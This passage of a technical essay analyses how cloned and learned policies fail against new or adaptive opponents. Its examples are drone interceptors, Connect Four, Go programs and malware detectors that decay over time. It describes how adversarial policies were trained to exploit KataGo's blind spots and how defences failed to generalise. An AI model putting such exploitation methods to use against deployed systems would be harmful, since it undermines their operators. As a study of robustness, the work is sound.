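The first term is the reward the interceptor would get from a best response to the intruder's policy, meaning the strategy that does best if that policy stays fixed. The second is the reward the interceptor gets when the intruder plays a best response to the interceptor's policy. The gap between them is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Researchers clone both players because they want to recover a whole equilibrium. An air force clones only its own side, so it cares how far the second term falls below the reward that equilibrium play would guarantee.

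Finding a best response to a fixed policy is simpler than playing against an opponent who adapts. Freihaut and colleagues point out that once one player commits to a policy, the game becomes a decision problem for the other player alone. Until the defender installs an update, the enemy can treat the interceptor as part of the environment and search by trial and error for a tactic that works.

### The interceptor in numbers

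All the figures in this example are invented. Skilled pilots bring down 95% of intruders that fly straight and 90% of those that turn. The cloned policy also succeeds against 95% of the straight fliers, but against only 40% of the turning ones. If a share $p$ of the intruders turn, the copy's overall success rate is

$$0.95\,(1-p)+0.40\,p = 0.95-0.55\,p.$$

| Share of intruders that turn | Pilots | Cloned policy | Difference in percentage points |
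|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in the recordings) | 95.0% | 94.5% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 91.0% | 51.0% | 40 |
| 100% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 50 |

The network's weights are the same in every row. The first row shows what a test against last summer's intruders would measure, and the half point there corresponds to the value gap. The last row shows the copy's result against a best response, if turning has no downside for the enemy.

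A larger test of the same kind would hardly help. In 1,000 chases where 1% of the intruders turn, the copy faces ten that turn and misses about six of them. If it missed all ten, its overall success rate would drop only from 94.5% to 94.1%. To detect this weakness, the unit would have to score the turning intruders separately, and it would do so only if somebody already suspected that turning mattered.

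The recordings may contain so few turns because turning made drones less likely to reach their targets. Suppose turning burns fuel and upsets navigation, so that only one in four of the turning drones that get past the defense reaches its target, while every straight flier that gets past does. Of 100 drones sent against the pilots, 5 would reach their targets if they all flew straight, but only 2.5 on average if they all turned, so a sensible enemy would stop turning. Against the copy, 100 straight fliers would still produce 5 hits, but 100 turning drones would produce 15, so an enemy that had abandoned turning would have reason to resume it.

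### States that the expert never visits

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proved that a copy can have a value gap of zero and still let an opponent gain a lot by exploiting it. Its example is a navigation app whose new version learns from the old version's route recommendations. If every driver obeys, the new version only has to match the old one on the roads those drivers use. A driver who ignores a recommendation may end up on a road where the old version never had to recommend a route.

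In the game Tang and colleagues use for their proof, expert play always follows one chain of states. If the first player deviates at the start, the game moves to a state that is not in the recordings. The copy takes the same actions as the expert in every recorded state and reaches each of those states as often as the expert does, but its action in the unrecorded state is arbitrary. The amount a player can gain by deviating, which they call regret, is then larger under the copy than under the expert, and the gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. Additional recordings would only contain more examples of the same chain.

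Assuming that the expert spends at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time in every state restores a bound on how much an adversary can exploit the copy, but the bound then includes a factor of $1/\beta$. If the rarest state takes up one step in 10,000, the factor is 10,000, and it can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

Freihaut and colleagues replaced this demand on every state with one on the states that an opponent would want to reach. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that the recorded experts were playing a Nash equilibrium. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned pair then satisfies

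$$\text{NashGap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\;\le\; \mathcal{C}\cdot\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\log\!\Big(\frac{2S}{\delta}\Big)\cdot\sqrt{\frac{S A}{N}}.$$

The logarithm and the square root together give the ordinary statistical error. $N$ is the number of recorded plays of the game, $S$ is the number of possible states, and $A$ is the number of actions open to the player with more choices. More states and actions mean fewer examples of each, which increases the error, while quadrupling $N$ halves it. The factor $8/(1-\gamma)^2$ accounts for the length of the game. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the game effectively lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 100 steps, and the factor is 80,000.

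The opponent enters through $\mathcal{C}$, the *concentrability coefficient*. Its part for a cloned interceptor is

$$\max_{\nu'\in \text{br}(\hat\mu)}\;\max_{s}\;\frac{d^{\,\mu_E,\nu'}(s)}{d^{\,\mu_E,\nu_E}(s)},$$

to which the full coefficient adds the matching number for the other player. The set $\text{br}(\hat\mu)$ contains the intruder's best responses to the copy, and $d(s)$ is the share of play spent in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The denominator is how common the state was when the experts played each other. The numerator is how common it would become if the intruder switched to a best response against the copy while the real pilots were still flying.

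The pilots appear in the numerator because the proof compares the copy with them in the situations that the new intruder creates. The defender has no recordings of the pilots facing this intruder, so the proof multiplies the average mismatch between copy and pilots over the recorded situations by the largest ratio, in case the mismatch is concentrated in the situations the intruder seeks out.

In the invented example with no cost to turning, the intruder's best response is to turn every time. Intruders turned in 1% of the recorded chases and would now turn in all chases, a ratio of about 100. Because $N$ is under a square root, keeping the same bound would take 10,000 times as many demonstrations. A real problem might need far fewer, since this is only an upper bound. But Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that in the hardest games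 the number must grow at least in proportion to a somewhat broader version of the coefficient, which would still mean a hundredfold increase.

If a best response leads to a state that the experts never visit, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite. For this case, Theorem 3.2 in *Learning Equilibria from Data* shows that for any algorithm that learns only from fixed recordings, there is a zero-sum game in which the expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, no matter how many demonstrations the algorithm receives. This is on the order of the largest possible gap. Knowing exactly how actions lead from one state to the next doesn't help. In the game that Freihaut and colleagues construct, each combination of actions in the critical state leads to a different state, so an engineer with a perfect simulator still cannot work out what the expert would have done.

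A move that would lose against the expert may beat the copy. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* has an example with only three states. From the first state, the second player can move to one where nobody gains anything or to a guessing game whose payoffs favor the first player. The guessing game loses against the expert, so in equilibrium the second player avoids it, and the recordings never show how the expert plays it. The copy has to guess how to play it, and the second player can profit from moving there. The turning intruders in the invented example are a milder case of this. When pilots are good at punishing a tactic, their recordings are likely to contain less of it.

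Switching to a better algorithm would not solve this problem if the developer kept the same recordings. Freihaut and colleagues also proved that, for any method limited to fixed recordings, the number of demonstrations required grows at least as fast as it does for behavior cloning as the accuracy target tightens.

### When a guarantee can be recovered

Bergerault and colleagues looked for conditions under which a small imitation error implies a small Nash gap. If the experts visit every state and the copy reproduces both the states and the actions exactly, the gap is zero. If either condition fails, the gap can be about as large as the game allows. For example, a copy that visits every state as often as the expert does can still have a large gap, because it may get there by different actions with very different rewards.

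They obtained a practical bound for experts whose strategies are dominant, meaning that each is best whatever the other players do. Let $\epsilon_{BC}$ be the average mismatch between the copy's action probabilities and the expert's in the recorded states, on a scale from 0 to 2. With $n$ players,

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi)\le \frac{2n\,\epsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

There is no concentrability coefficient here, because a player with a dominant strategy has no reason to change it when a copy replaces the expert on the other side. An attack drone with no fuel to spare for maneuvers would come close to this case, since its best choice would be to fly straight against either the pilots or their copy. The copy still has to be very accurate for the bound to be informative. The largest possible Nash gap is $2/(1-\gamma)$, so with two players and an effective length of 100 steps, the mismatch must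 be below 0.005.

For other games, the bound has an extra term $\delta(\epsilon_{BC})$ in the numerator, which measures how far a player's best response can move when the other players' policies change slightly. If a tiny flaw in the copy makes a completely different tactic best for the enemy, this term can reach its maximum of 2, and the bound becomes useless. To calculate the term, a defender would need to know how the enemy's best tactic depends on the interceptor's policy, which is much of what the defender was trying to find out.

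The impossibility results also treat all states as unrelated, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage by features, the numbers that describe a state to the policy. Suppose an interceptor's network receives only the intruder's relative position and how fast the line of sight rotates. A turn that no intruder has made before might then produce much the same inputs as a gust in a recorded chase, and the response copied from that chase might work. The feature-based coefficient is never larger than the older one and can be much smaller.

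Coarse features make new situations look familiar, but they also lump together situations that require different actions. In a small grid game where two players race to a corner, Viano and colleagues found that cloning failed with two descriptions of the state and succeeded with a third, which came from a neural network. They acknowledge that good features are hard to find. Estimating the coefficient for a given problem also remains an open problem, so a developer cannot yet calculate whether a network will generalize to a new enemy maneuver.

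### How much carries over to combat

The most pessimistic theorems prove that a faithful copy of an expert can be exploited in some games, but they do not show that air defense is one of them. The Nash gap is also calculated for an opponent who already knows the best response. A real enemy has to find it, and the formulas do not measure whether that takes days or years.

The assumption that recorded experts play a Nash equilibrium is also unrealistic for pilots and drone crews, who are still learning about each other. An enemy who is still experimenting tries tactics that an equilibrium player would avoid, so wartime recordings may cover more situations than they would if both sides played an equilibrium. But pilots who are not at equilibrium have exploitable habits, and the copy inherits them. Tang and colleagues account for this by splitting the gain from a deviation into parts. One part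 is what the same deviation would have gained against the expert, and better copying cannot reduce it.

The enemy is limited by what its aircraft can do and by how much a maneuver reduces their chance of reaching their targets. Tang and colleagues define regret over a chosen set of deviations, so an analyst can leave out anything the enemy's aircraft cannot do. A slow propeller-driven drone can perform only a few maneuvers, and the defender might be able to record pilots against most of them. The reduced chance of reaching a target protects the defender less when the copy has a serious weakness. In the invented example, turning stops helping the enemy only if fewer than one in twelve of the turning drones that get past the copy still reach their targets. Against the pilots, it stops helping as soon as fewer than half do.

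The most useful way around the impossibility results is to have an expert who can answer new questions. Tang and colleagues' version of DAgger for games queries the expert about every possible deviation by every player, which restores the guarantee but is far too slow when there are many deviations. Freihaut and colleagues instead train an opponent to reach the states where the copy and the expert disagree most, and ask the expert about those. The number of questions in their first version grows with the eighth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the permitted Nash gap takes 256 times as many. Their later method first learns how to reach every state an opponent could plausibly bring about, then queries the expert along the way. With this method, halving the gap takes only four times as many questions. In the method of Viano and colleagues, which beat plain cloning at Connect Four, the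 theoretical number of questions depends on the number of features describing a state rather than the number of states.

An air-defense unit could do something similar by having a friendly drone play the intruder and fly the maneuvers on which the network and the pilots disagree. In the invented example, a few days of chasing turning drones might produce more useful data than another summer of ordinary interceptions. But the theorems assume that the expert already knows the right action in every state. Pilots who have never chased a jet-powered Shahed have to learn how before they can teach a network. Until then, their answers are partly guesses, and a network that copied them perfectly would be no better than the pilots.

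## Experiments with learned policies facing new opponents

A cloned policy can fail completely even when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor through forests by copying an expert. The policy's commands almost exactly matched the expert's on recorded flights, but it completed none of its 60 missions when it flew on its own. The only obstacles were trees, so this failure is a good baseline for judging experiments in which an opponent changes.

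### A cloned pilot in a simulated forest

The expert was a planning program with a complete map of the trees. The cloned policy instead used a forward-facing camera that measured color and distance across a 73-degree view, along with the location of the next waypoint, its measured velocity and its last velocity command. Each mission had three to six waypoints, 10 to 40 meters apart, and a time limit.

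Lee trained the cloned policy on about 5.5 million recorded frames and tested it on 5,000 frames from other flights. The median difference between its next velocity command and the expert's was 0.02 meters per second. In free flight, it failed all 60 missions, crashing in 52% of them and running out of time in the rest. Two other cloned versions also failed every mission.

Lee used a swap test to find out which inputs the network relied on. The test takes two recorded frames from different moments, replaces one input of the first with the same input from the second, and measures how much the network's command changes. The expert's commands in two such frames differ by a median of 1.13 meters per second, so swapping an input that guides the drone should change the command by a good part of that. Swapping either the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. Swapping the previous command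 changed it by 0.85, bringing it within 0.31 of the expert's command in the second frame, which shows that the network was mostly repeating its previous command.

Repeating the last command scores well on recordings because the expert flies smoothly. The expert's consecutive commands usually differ by no more than about 0.02 meters per second, which is also the copy's median error. In free flight, the last command comes from the copy itself, so a copy that drifts toward a tree keeps drifting. Researchers call this the copycat problem. Hiding the last command did not fix it, because the network repeated its measured velocity instead.

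The cloning objective allows this shortcut because the command changes little in most frames of a smooth flight. Recordings of interceptors chasing drones that fly straight are probably smooth too, so a network cloned from them could take the same shortcut and still do well on held-out recordings.

### What DAgger repaired

DAgger, in which the expert corrects the copy in situations the copy's own actions lead to, produced the first successes. In each round, the latest policy flew 201 practice missions. The expert worked out what it would have done at every moment and took over the controls when a safety check failed. After one round, the new policy completed 38 of 180 test missions (21%) on its own. The completion rate was 13% after a second round and between 11% and 16% for four variants trained with a third round.

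Lee trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be luck, but the extra rounds clearly did not bring the copies close to the expert. In situations from the copies' own flights, their commands still differed from the expert's by about 0.5 meters per second, and more than a fifth pointed over 45 degrees away. The first DAgger policy responded to the camera image in some of these situations, but on the expert's recordings it still repeated its last command.

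Lee also tried to remove the shortcut directly. The policy still copied when Lee gave extra weight to frames in which the expert changed its command. Withholding both the last command and the velocity stopped the copying, but the resulting policy imitated the expert poorly and completed only 13% of the missions.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the best available policy can match the expert. Here the expert had information about trees outside the camera's view, which the network could not learn to avoid from its images. In its own flights, the expert moved in a direction without usable camera coverage in less than 4% of frames, but in the situations the first DAgger policy got into, it recommended such a direction in 34% of frames. The same problem could arise if pilots corrected an interceptor's network while looking at a radar display and the interceptor itself received no radar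 data.

The success rate in the practice flights was a misleading measure of progress. It rose from 74% in the first round to 94% in the third, but the expert was still flying more than a third of the time in the third round. The success rate of any weapon that a person helps to fly partly reflects that person's flying, so it is a weak measure of the software.

A hand-written safety layer, or shield, helped most. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds, alters commands that would bring the drone too close to them, and backs the drone out of tight spaces. With the shield, the first DAgger policy completed 52% of the missions instead of 21%, and its crash rate fell from 72% to 22%. Timeouts rose from 3% to 23%, because the shield often slowed or interrupted the flight. Lee had revised the shield after trying it on 36 of the test missions, but the success rate on the other 144 was also 52%.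 The shield treats obstacles as fixed where the camera last detected them. This works for trees, and the tests included no wind or moving objects. The drone also averaged little more than one meter per second, far below the speed of an interceptor.

### Connect Four against unfamiliar opponents

Connect Four allows a cleaner test of new opponents because a solver program can find the best move in any position. The first player can always force a win. Viano and colleagues cloned the solver's play as first player and tested the copy against six opponents. Five chose moves with increasing amounts of randomness. The sixth was an approximate best response to the copy, which led the copy into unfamiliar positions and played perfectly once the copy had made a losing mistake. The table gives the share of games won by the copy and by a second policy, which Viano and colleagues trained by querying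 the solver in a much wider range of positions.

| Opponent | Plain cloning | Cloning with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Least random | 0% | 32% |
| Second level | 5% | 60% |
| Third level | 21% | 81% |
| Fourth level | 40% | 92% |
| Most random | 54% | 97% |

The copy had learned from a player that can always win, but it never beat the opponent built to exploit it. It also never beat the least random of the ordinary opponents, which was not looking for weaknesses. Even against the most random opponent, whose choices among the seven columns were fairly close to chance, the copy won only about half the games. Its poor results therefore came mostly from positions missing from the recordings, which an opponent could reach without knowing anything about the copy.

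Querying the solver fixed much of this, but the better policy still won only 21% of its games against the approximate best response. The solver helped this opponent recognize every mistake, and no enemy air force has that help. The averages also come from only three training runs, and Viano and colleagues note that more tuning might improve the results.

The experiments also compared ways to choose the practice positions. On a small grid, a practice opponent that moved at random was good enough, and slightly better than one trained to seek out situations with little data. In a second game, an opponent could exploit the copy only after making one particular sequence of eight two-way choices. Random practice did poorly there, while the trained opponent found the sequence. By analogy, a friendly drone that made random turns might give an interceptor enough practice against simple evasion, but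 it could easily miss a tactic that takes several steps.

### Interceptors trained against a learning evader

Reinforcement learning avoids the copycat problem because it has no expert to copy, but the policy still depends on the opponents it trained against. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two simulated quadrotors together, a pursuer with a net and an evader with the same flying abilities. Each had to adapt as the other improved, and the training curves showed several cycles of this adaptation before leveling off.

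Gavin and colleagues then tested the pursuer against two evaders from outside its training. One hovered in place, and the other followed a simple rule that steered it away from the pursuer and the walls. They ran the same tests with two conventional pursuers. Pure pursuit flies straight at the target's current position, and the other method was a variant of proportional navigation. Each pairing met in 10,000 chases of up to ten seconds. These are the catch rates in an arena 40 meters wide:

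| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Rule-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |
| Proportional navigation variant | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |

The learned pursuer did best against the opponent it had trained with and worst against a stationary, hovering drone, where it ran out of time in 74% of the chases. Gavin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Their evader always tried to escape during training, so the pursuer probably never encountered one that stayed still. The researchers add that an agent trained only against the latest version of its opponent tends to forget how to handle earlier ones, and they suggest training against a more varied set of opponents.

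Against the learned pursuer, the evader escaped in 76% of chases by hovering but in only 32% by using the evasive flying it had learned. Gavin and colleagues took the leveling off of the training curves as a sign that the two policies were approaching a Nash equilibrium. Judged by escapes, they were not, because at an equilibrium the evader could not do better by switching to hovering. A level training curve therefore does not show that a policy is hard to exploit.

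A pursuer trained and tested in a smaller arena, eight meters wide, caught the hovering drone 91% of the time. Gavin and colleagues think the closer walls forced the evader to slow down more often during training, which gave the pursuer some practice against nearly stationary targets. If so, the pursuer failed in the large arena because it had too little of this practice, not because hovering targets are hard to catch.

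The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conventional pursuers, which did not account for the walls. Pure pursuit crashed in about three quarters of its chases against the learned evader in the large arena, but open sky has no walls. All the pursuers also received their target's exact position and velocity. In the only test outside the simulator, a real pursuer caught a simulated evader seven times during a 28-second flight in an indoor arena with motion-capture cameras.

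### Fixed-wing interception with a camera

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small interceptor airplane that relies on an ordinary camera instead of perfect information. A detector draws a box around the target, a filter estimates the target's position and motion from a series of boxes, and a network trained by reinforcement learning moves the control surfaces. The paper compares this controller in simulation with proportional navigation and pure pursuit, giving all three the same camera estimates.

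The learned controller intercepted targets that accelerated hard 78% of the time, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. Each test condition had 144 simulated engagements, so chance could explain the gap between the two classical guidance laws but probably not the learned controller's lead. The learned controller handled difficult motion better, but the simulated targets did not react to the interceptor, so the result does not show that it would keep its lead against an enemy who studied it.

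The order reversed for targets that flew straight at 20 meters per second. Pure pursuit hit 91.8% of them and the learned controller 70.2%. The controller had trained on target speeds of only up to 12 meters per second along each axis, so these targets were partly outside its training range. It also hit 83% of targets in chases from behind, which made up most of its training, but only 47% when the approach was at 45 degrees, where proportional navigation did better. An enemy can make both changes without knowing anything about neural networks, because a faster engine changes the target's speed and a new route can change the angle at which the interceptor meets it.

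The camera caused some of the classical laws' poor results. Missiles that use proportional navigation usually have a seeker that swivels to keep the target in view, but this camera was fixed to the airframe, so a turn could take the target out of view. Both classical laws did better with an ideal simulated camera that covered 180 degrees and never missed a target in view, but the learned controller also improved and stayed ahead. Figures such as the 54% for proportional navigation therefore apply to this camera and hand-tuned autopilot, not to the method in general.

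Van Hamersveld and colleagues also flew their controller outdoors against a real airplane whose pilot tried to evade it. Three of six engagements succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% for the true success rate. The pilots took over at the last moment to prevent a collision, and the target's flight log was corrupted, so the researchers estimated the distances from video at about 3, 6 and 8 meters. In the second and third cases, the interceptor may have come closer than the measured images show. The simulation counted only approaches within 3 meters as interceptions. The researchers did not fly the classical laws for comparison. The target's airspeed was around 15 meters per second, less than a quarter of what a fast Shahed reaches.

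In one failure, the detector locked onto a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators also mistook for the target. The controller chased it as it would the real target. Better steering would not have helped, because the controller could not tell false detections from real ones, and the simulator had never included false detections.

### Intruders on preset paths

In many interception studies, the intruder follows a path that the researchers chose in advance, so the studies don't test adaptation. In *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics*, Anoruo, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated interceptor on intruders flying ellipses, then also tested it on spirals and figure eights, which tests whether it can handle unfamiliar paths. Their best policy caught roughly 60% of intruders at speeds up to 8 meters per second. But every intruder kept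 a constant speed and ignored the interceptor, which Anoruo and colleagues acknowledge doesn't represent an adversary. They also assumed that the interceptor could always see its target. Their success rate therefore doesn't show how well the policy would work once an enemy began to respond.

### Adversarial policies against Go programs

The clearest experiments with an opponent trained against a fixed policy come from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could query KataGo's network and play against it as often as training required. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

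Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it defeated KataGo by creating a type of position that KataGo consistently misjudged. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness, and the adversary won some games against them without further training. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the approach and used it to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without computer help.

KataGo had not cloned human experts, so imitation did not cause this failure. KataGo also examines many possible continuations before each move, whereas the drone policies above react to recent observations. Training on a very large number of strong games gave it little protection against an opponent that played unlike any strong player.

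KataGo's developer then added positions of this type to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The added training worked against the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 91% of its games. For the second defense, they alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. After several rounds, a newly trained adversary still won 81% of its games. The third defense was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, and an adversary trained against it won 78% of its games.

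Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original one. The defenders had a perfect simulator, fixed rules and examples of the weakness they were trying to remove, but their fixes still did not generalize far. Air-defense developers have none of these advantages. A retrained interceptor that passes a test against last month's enemy tactic may therefore remain vulnerable to a similar one, and the developer needs to test it against a newly trained opponent to find out.

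### What cloning adds to the problem

None of these experiments compared a cloned policy, a policy trained by reward and a classical guidance law on the same task, so their results cannot be used to rank the three methods. They do help to separate failures caused by imitation from failures caused by a new opponent. Copying the last command, lacking examples of recovery, and learning from an expert who can see more than the copy are problems of imitation, and they can make a policy fail even when there is no opponent, as in a forest of stationary trees. In Connect Four, too, much of the copy's weakness disappeared when it could query the expert in more positions.

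The remaining problem affects every kind of learned policy, because an opponent can train against any fixed policy. Examples include the loss to the approximate best response in Connect Four and the defeats of KataGo. In a related case, the pursuer that couldn't catch a hovering drone had trained against too few opponents.

Classical guidance has no training opponents to overfit to, but the drone experiments tested it less severely than the Go researchers tested KataGo. Gavin and colleagues trained their evader against the learned pursuer rather than proportional navigation, and van Hamersveld and colleagues used targets that did not react. An evader trained to beat a classical guidance law might do much better against it than any evader in these tests.

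An enemy that has to send real drones would find such weaknesses far more slowly than these programs did. Gavin and colleagues' training amounted to more than 200 days of simulated flight, completed in about an hour and a half. An enemy without a good model of the interceptor cannot run its search in a simulator. The slower search offers some protection against opponents like the Go adversary, which needed long training against its particular victim. It offers much less when the tactic that exploits the weakness is as easy to find as hovering or, in Connect Four, playing a few random moves.

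## How malware detectors decay over months and years

In simulator and board game experiments, opponents can practice against a fixed policy as often as they like, so the results show how badly a policy can fail but not how long a real enemy would take to make it fail. The best public evidence on timing comes from malware detectors, programs that classify software as harmful (malware) or harmless. Malware writers earn money when their programs get past detectors, and they have kept changing them for years.

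Researchers can measure this decay because large archives of dated software exist. AndroZoo holds more than 22 million Android apps, each with a date and many with a count of the antivirus programs that flagged them. A researcher can train a detector on apps from 2014 and then test it on apps from each later month. No public archive allows the same kind of test for weapons.

The labels are good but not perfect. The main Android studies count an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it and as harmless if none does. They leave out the apps in between, which were about 13% of the archive in one count. Excluding these apps probably makes the detectors look better than they are.

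The malware authors of 2016 were trying to get past commercial antivirus products and app stores, not these detectors, most of which researchers trained years later. Android itself also kept changing, so the records mix tactical drift with ordinary drift. A detector that enemies study directly could decay faster.

### Testing in the order of time

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, asked why malware was still a problem when published detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines two kinds of error in one number:

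$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of malicious apps the detector catches, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of harmless apps it flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The researchers traced many of the high scores to test conditions that could never occur in practice, and they proposed three rules to prevent this.

Under the first rule, every training app must be older than every test app. Researchers often shuffle all their apps and split them at random instead. Since malware comes in families of near-copies, the training set then usually includes a close variant of the malware in the test set, sometimes one that appeared later.

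The second rule requires the malware and harmless apps to come from the same period. If the harmless apps are newer, the detector may learn to recognize recent Android functions instead of malware. Similarly, a model trained on enemy drones filmed in winter and friendly ones filmed in summer could learn to tell them apart by season.

The third rule is that the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which Pendlebury and colleagues estimate at about 10% for Android. A test set that is 90% malware inflates F1 because it contains few harmless apps that the detector could wrongly flag.

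They applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin, a simple classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.91 on shuffled apps and 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android functions, fell from 0.97 in a shuffled test with 90% malware to 0.32 under all three rules.

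To summarize decay in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the *area under time*, or AUT:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 f_1+f_2+\dots+f_{N-1}+\tfrac12 f_N}{N-1}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score, usually F1, in test month $k$, and $N$ is the number of months. This is an average over time in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in five successive months. The numerator is 0.45 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.55, and dividing by 4 gives an AUT of about 0.64. A detector that scored 0.64 every month would have about the same AUT, but it would probably score much higher than the first detector in the sixth month.

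Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) therefore also calculated the score for shorter periods in *TESSERACT*, an extended study of 259,230 apps from five years. Drebin, again trained on 2014, scored 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016, and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. The quarterly scores were less regular. They fell to 0.31 in early 2017, rose to 0.55 by the third quarter of 2018, and then dropped to 0.14, perhaps partly because the archive had collected fewer apps by then. A neural network with the same inputs did better in the second year but no better over all four years. The scores were too uneven for anyone to have set a sensible date in advance for retiring the detector.

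Decay also depended on the kind of software. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97, though over only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, which gives attackers less room to change their malware. If they are right, a detector for a slowly changing class of aircraft should stay accurate longer than one for cheap drones that workshops rebuild every few weeks.

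### Twelve years of Android apps

The longest record is in Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, a collection of just over one million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, without 2015. The researchers trained four types of detector on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a test without much drift. These are the results for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees:

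| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector went from missing one malicious app in 57 to missing almost two in three, yet it flagged slightly fewer harmless apps. An operator who watched only for false alarms would have concluded that it was getting better. The other three types of detector also missed far more malware, and none flagged more harmless apps in the last period than at the start. Haque and colleagues think harmless apps behave more consistently over time.

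The averages combine years with very different scores. The standard deviation of F1 was about 28 percentage points for both 2016–2017 and 2018–2025. Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024.

Some of the change in F1 may come from the mix of apps. Haque and colleagues wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps in each year, but they found too little malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. Those years include both sharp drops in F1. A detector that misses 64.1% of malware and flags 1.3% of harmless apps has an F1 of 52% if half the apps are malicious, 49% if a tenth are, and 36% if one in fifty is. The miss rate doesn't depend on the mix in this way, so its rise from 1.7% to 64.1% is better evidence of decay than the fall in F1.

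A detector's miss rate can level off after an early rise. Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an older dataset, API Graph, training on data from 2012. LightGBM missed 22% of the malware in 2013, 48% in 2014, and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018.

### Failures that the overall score conceals

In a shorter test, however, a detector hardly aged by the usual measure of ranking. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained LightGBM on three months of BODMAS, a collection of date-stamped Windows programs, and tested it on the following eleven months. The ranking measure, which is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one, never fell below 99.86%.

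But a detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Canale had set the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In two later months the detector flagged 0.35% and 0.62%, which is up to about six false alarms per 1,000 harmless files instead of the expected one. Malware from new families also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from families it had trained on.

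An overall detection rate would hardly reveal the problem with new families. If 18% of the malware is new and the detector catches only 70% of it, but catches 98% of the rest, the overall rate is still about 93%. The average in the invented interceptor example obscured the poor results against turning intruders in the same way.

Misses increased in LAMDA without a rise in false alarms, whereas false alarms were among the first problems to appear in BODMAS. The two studies differ in operating system, time span and much else. Another of Canale's experiments shows how a change in harmless software alone can cause false alarms. A neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar software tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools absent from its training data. A detector that used structural features of the files remained accurate.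 For a weapon, the equivalent of the unfamiliar tools would be a new friendly drone or a civilian aircraft absent from the training footage.

### What retraining achieves

Retraining helps a great deal, and it doesn't require a label for every new app. In selective labeling, which researchers call active learning, the detector picks out the apps it is least sure about, experts label only those, and the detector trains on them. Pendlebury and colleagues and Kan and colleagues both simulated monthly updates to Drebin with different amounts of labeling:

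| Share of new apps labeled each month | Labels over two years | AUT over two years | Labels over four years | AUT over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 201,490 | 0.79 |

The two-year columns come from Pendlebury and colleagues and the four-year columns from Kan and colleagues. In both studies, labeling 1% of the apps, or little more than one a day, gave about half the benefit of labeling them all. Labeling every app would have taken about 100 labels a day in the first study and 140 in the second. Both studies cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 a day. Even with every app labeled, neither detector regained its score on shuffled apps, because each month brought malware it had not yet trained on.

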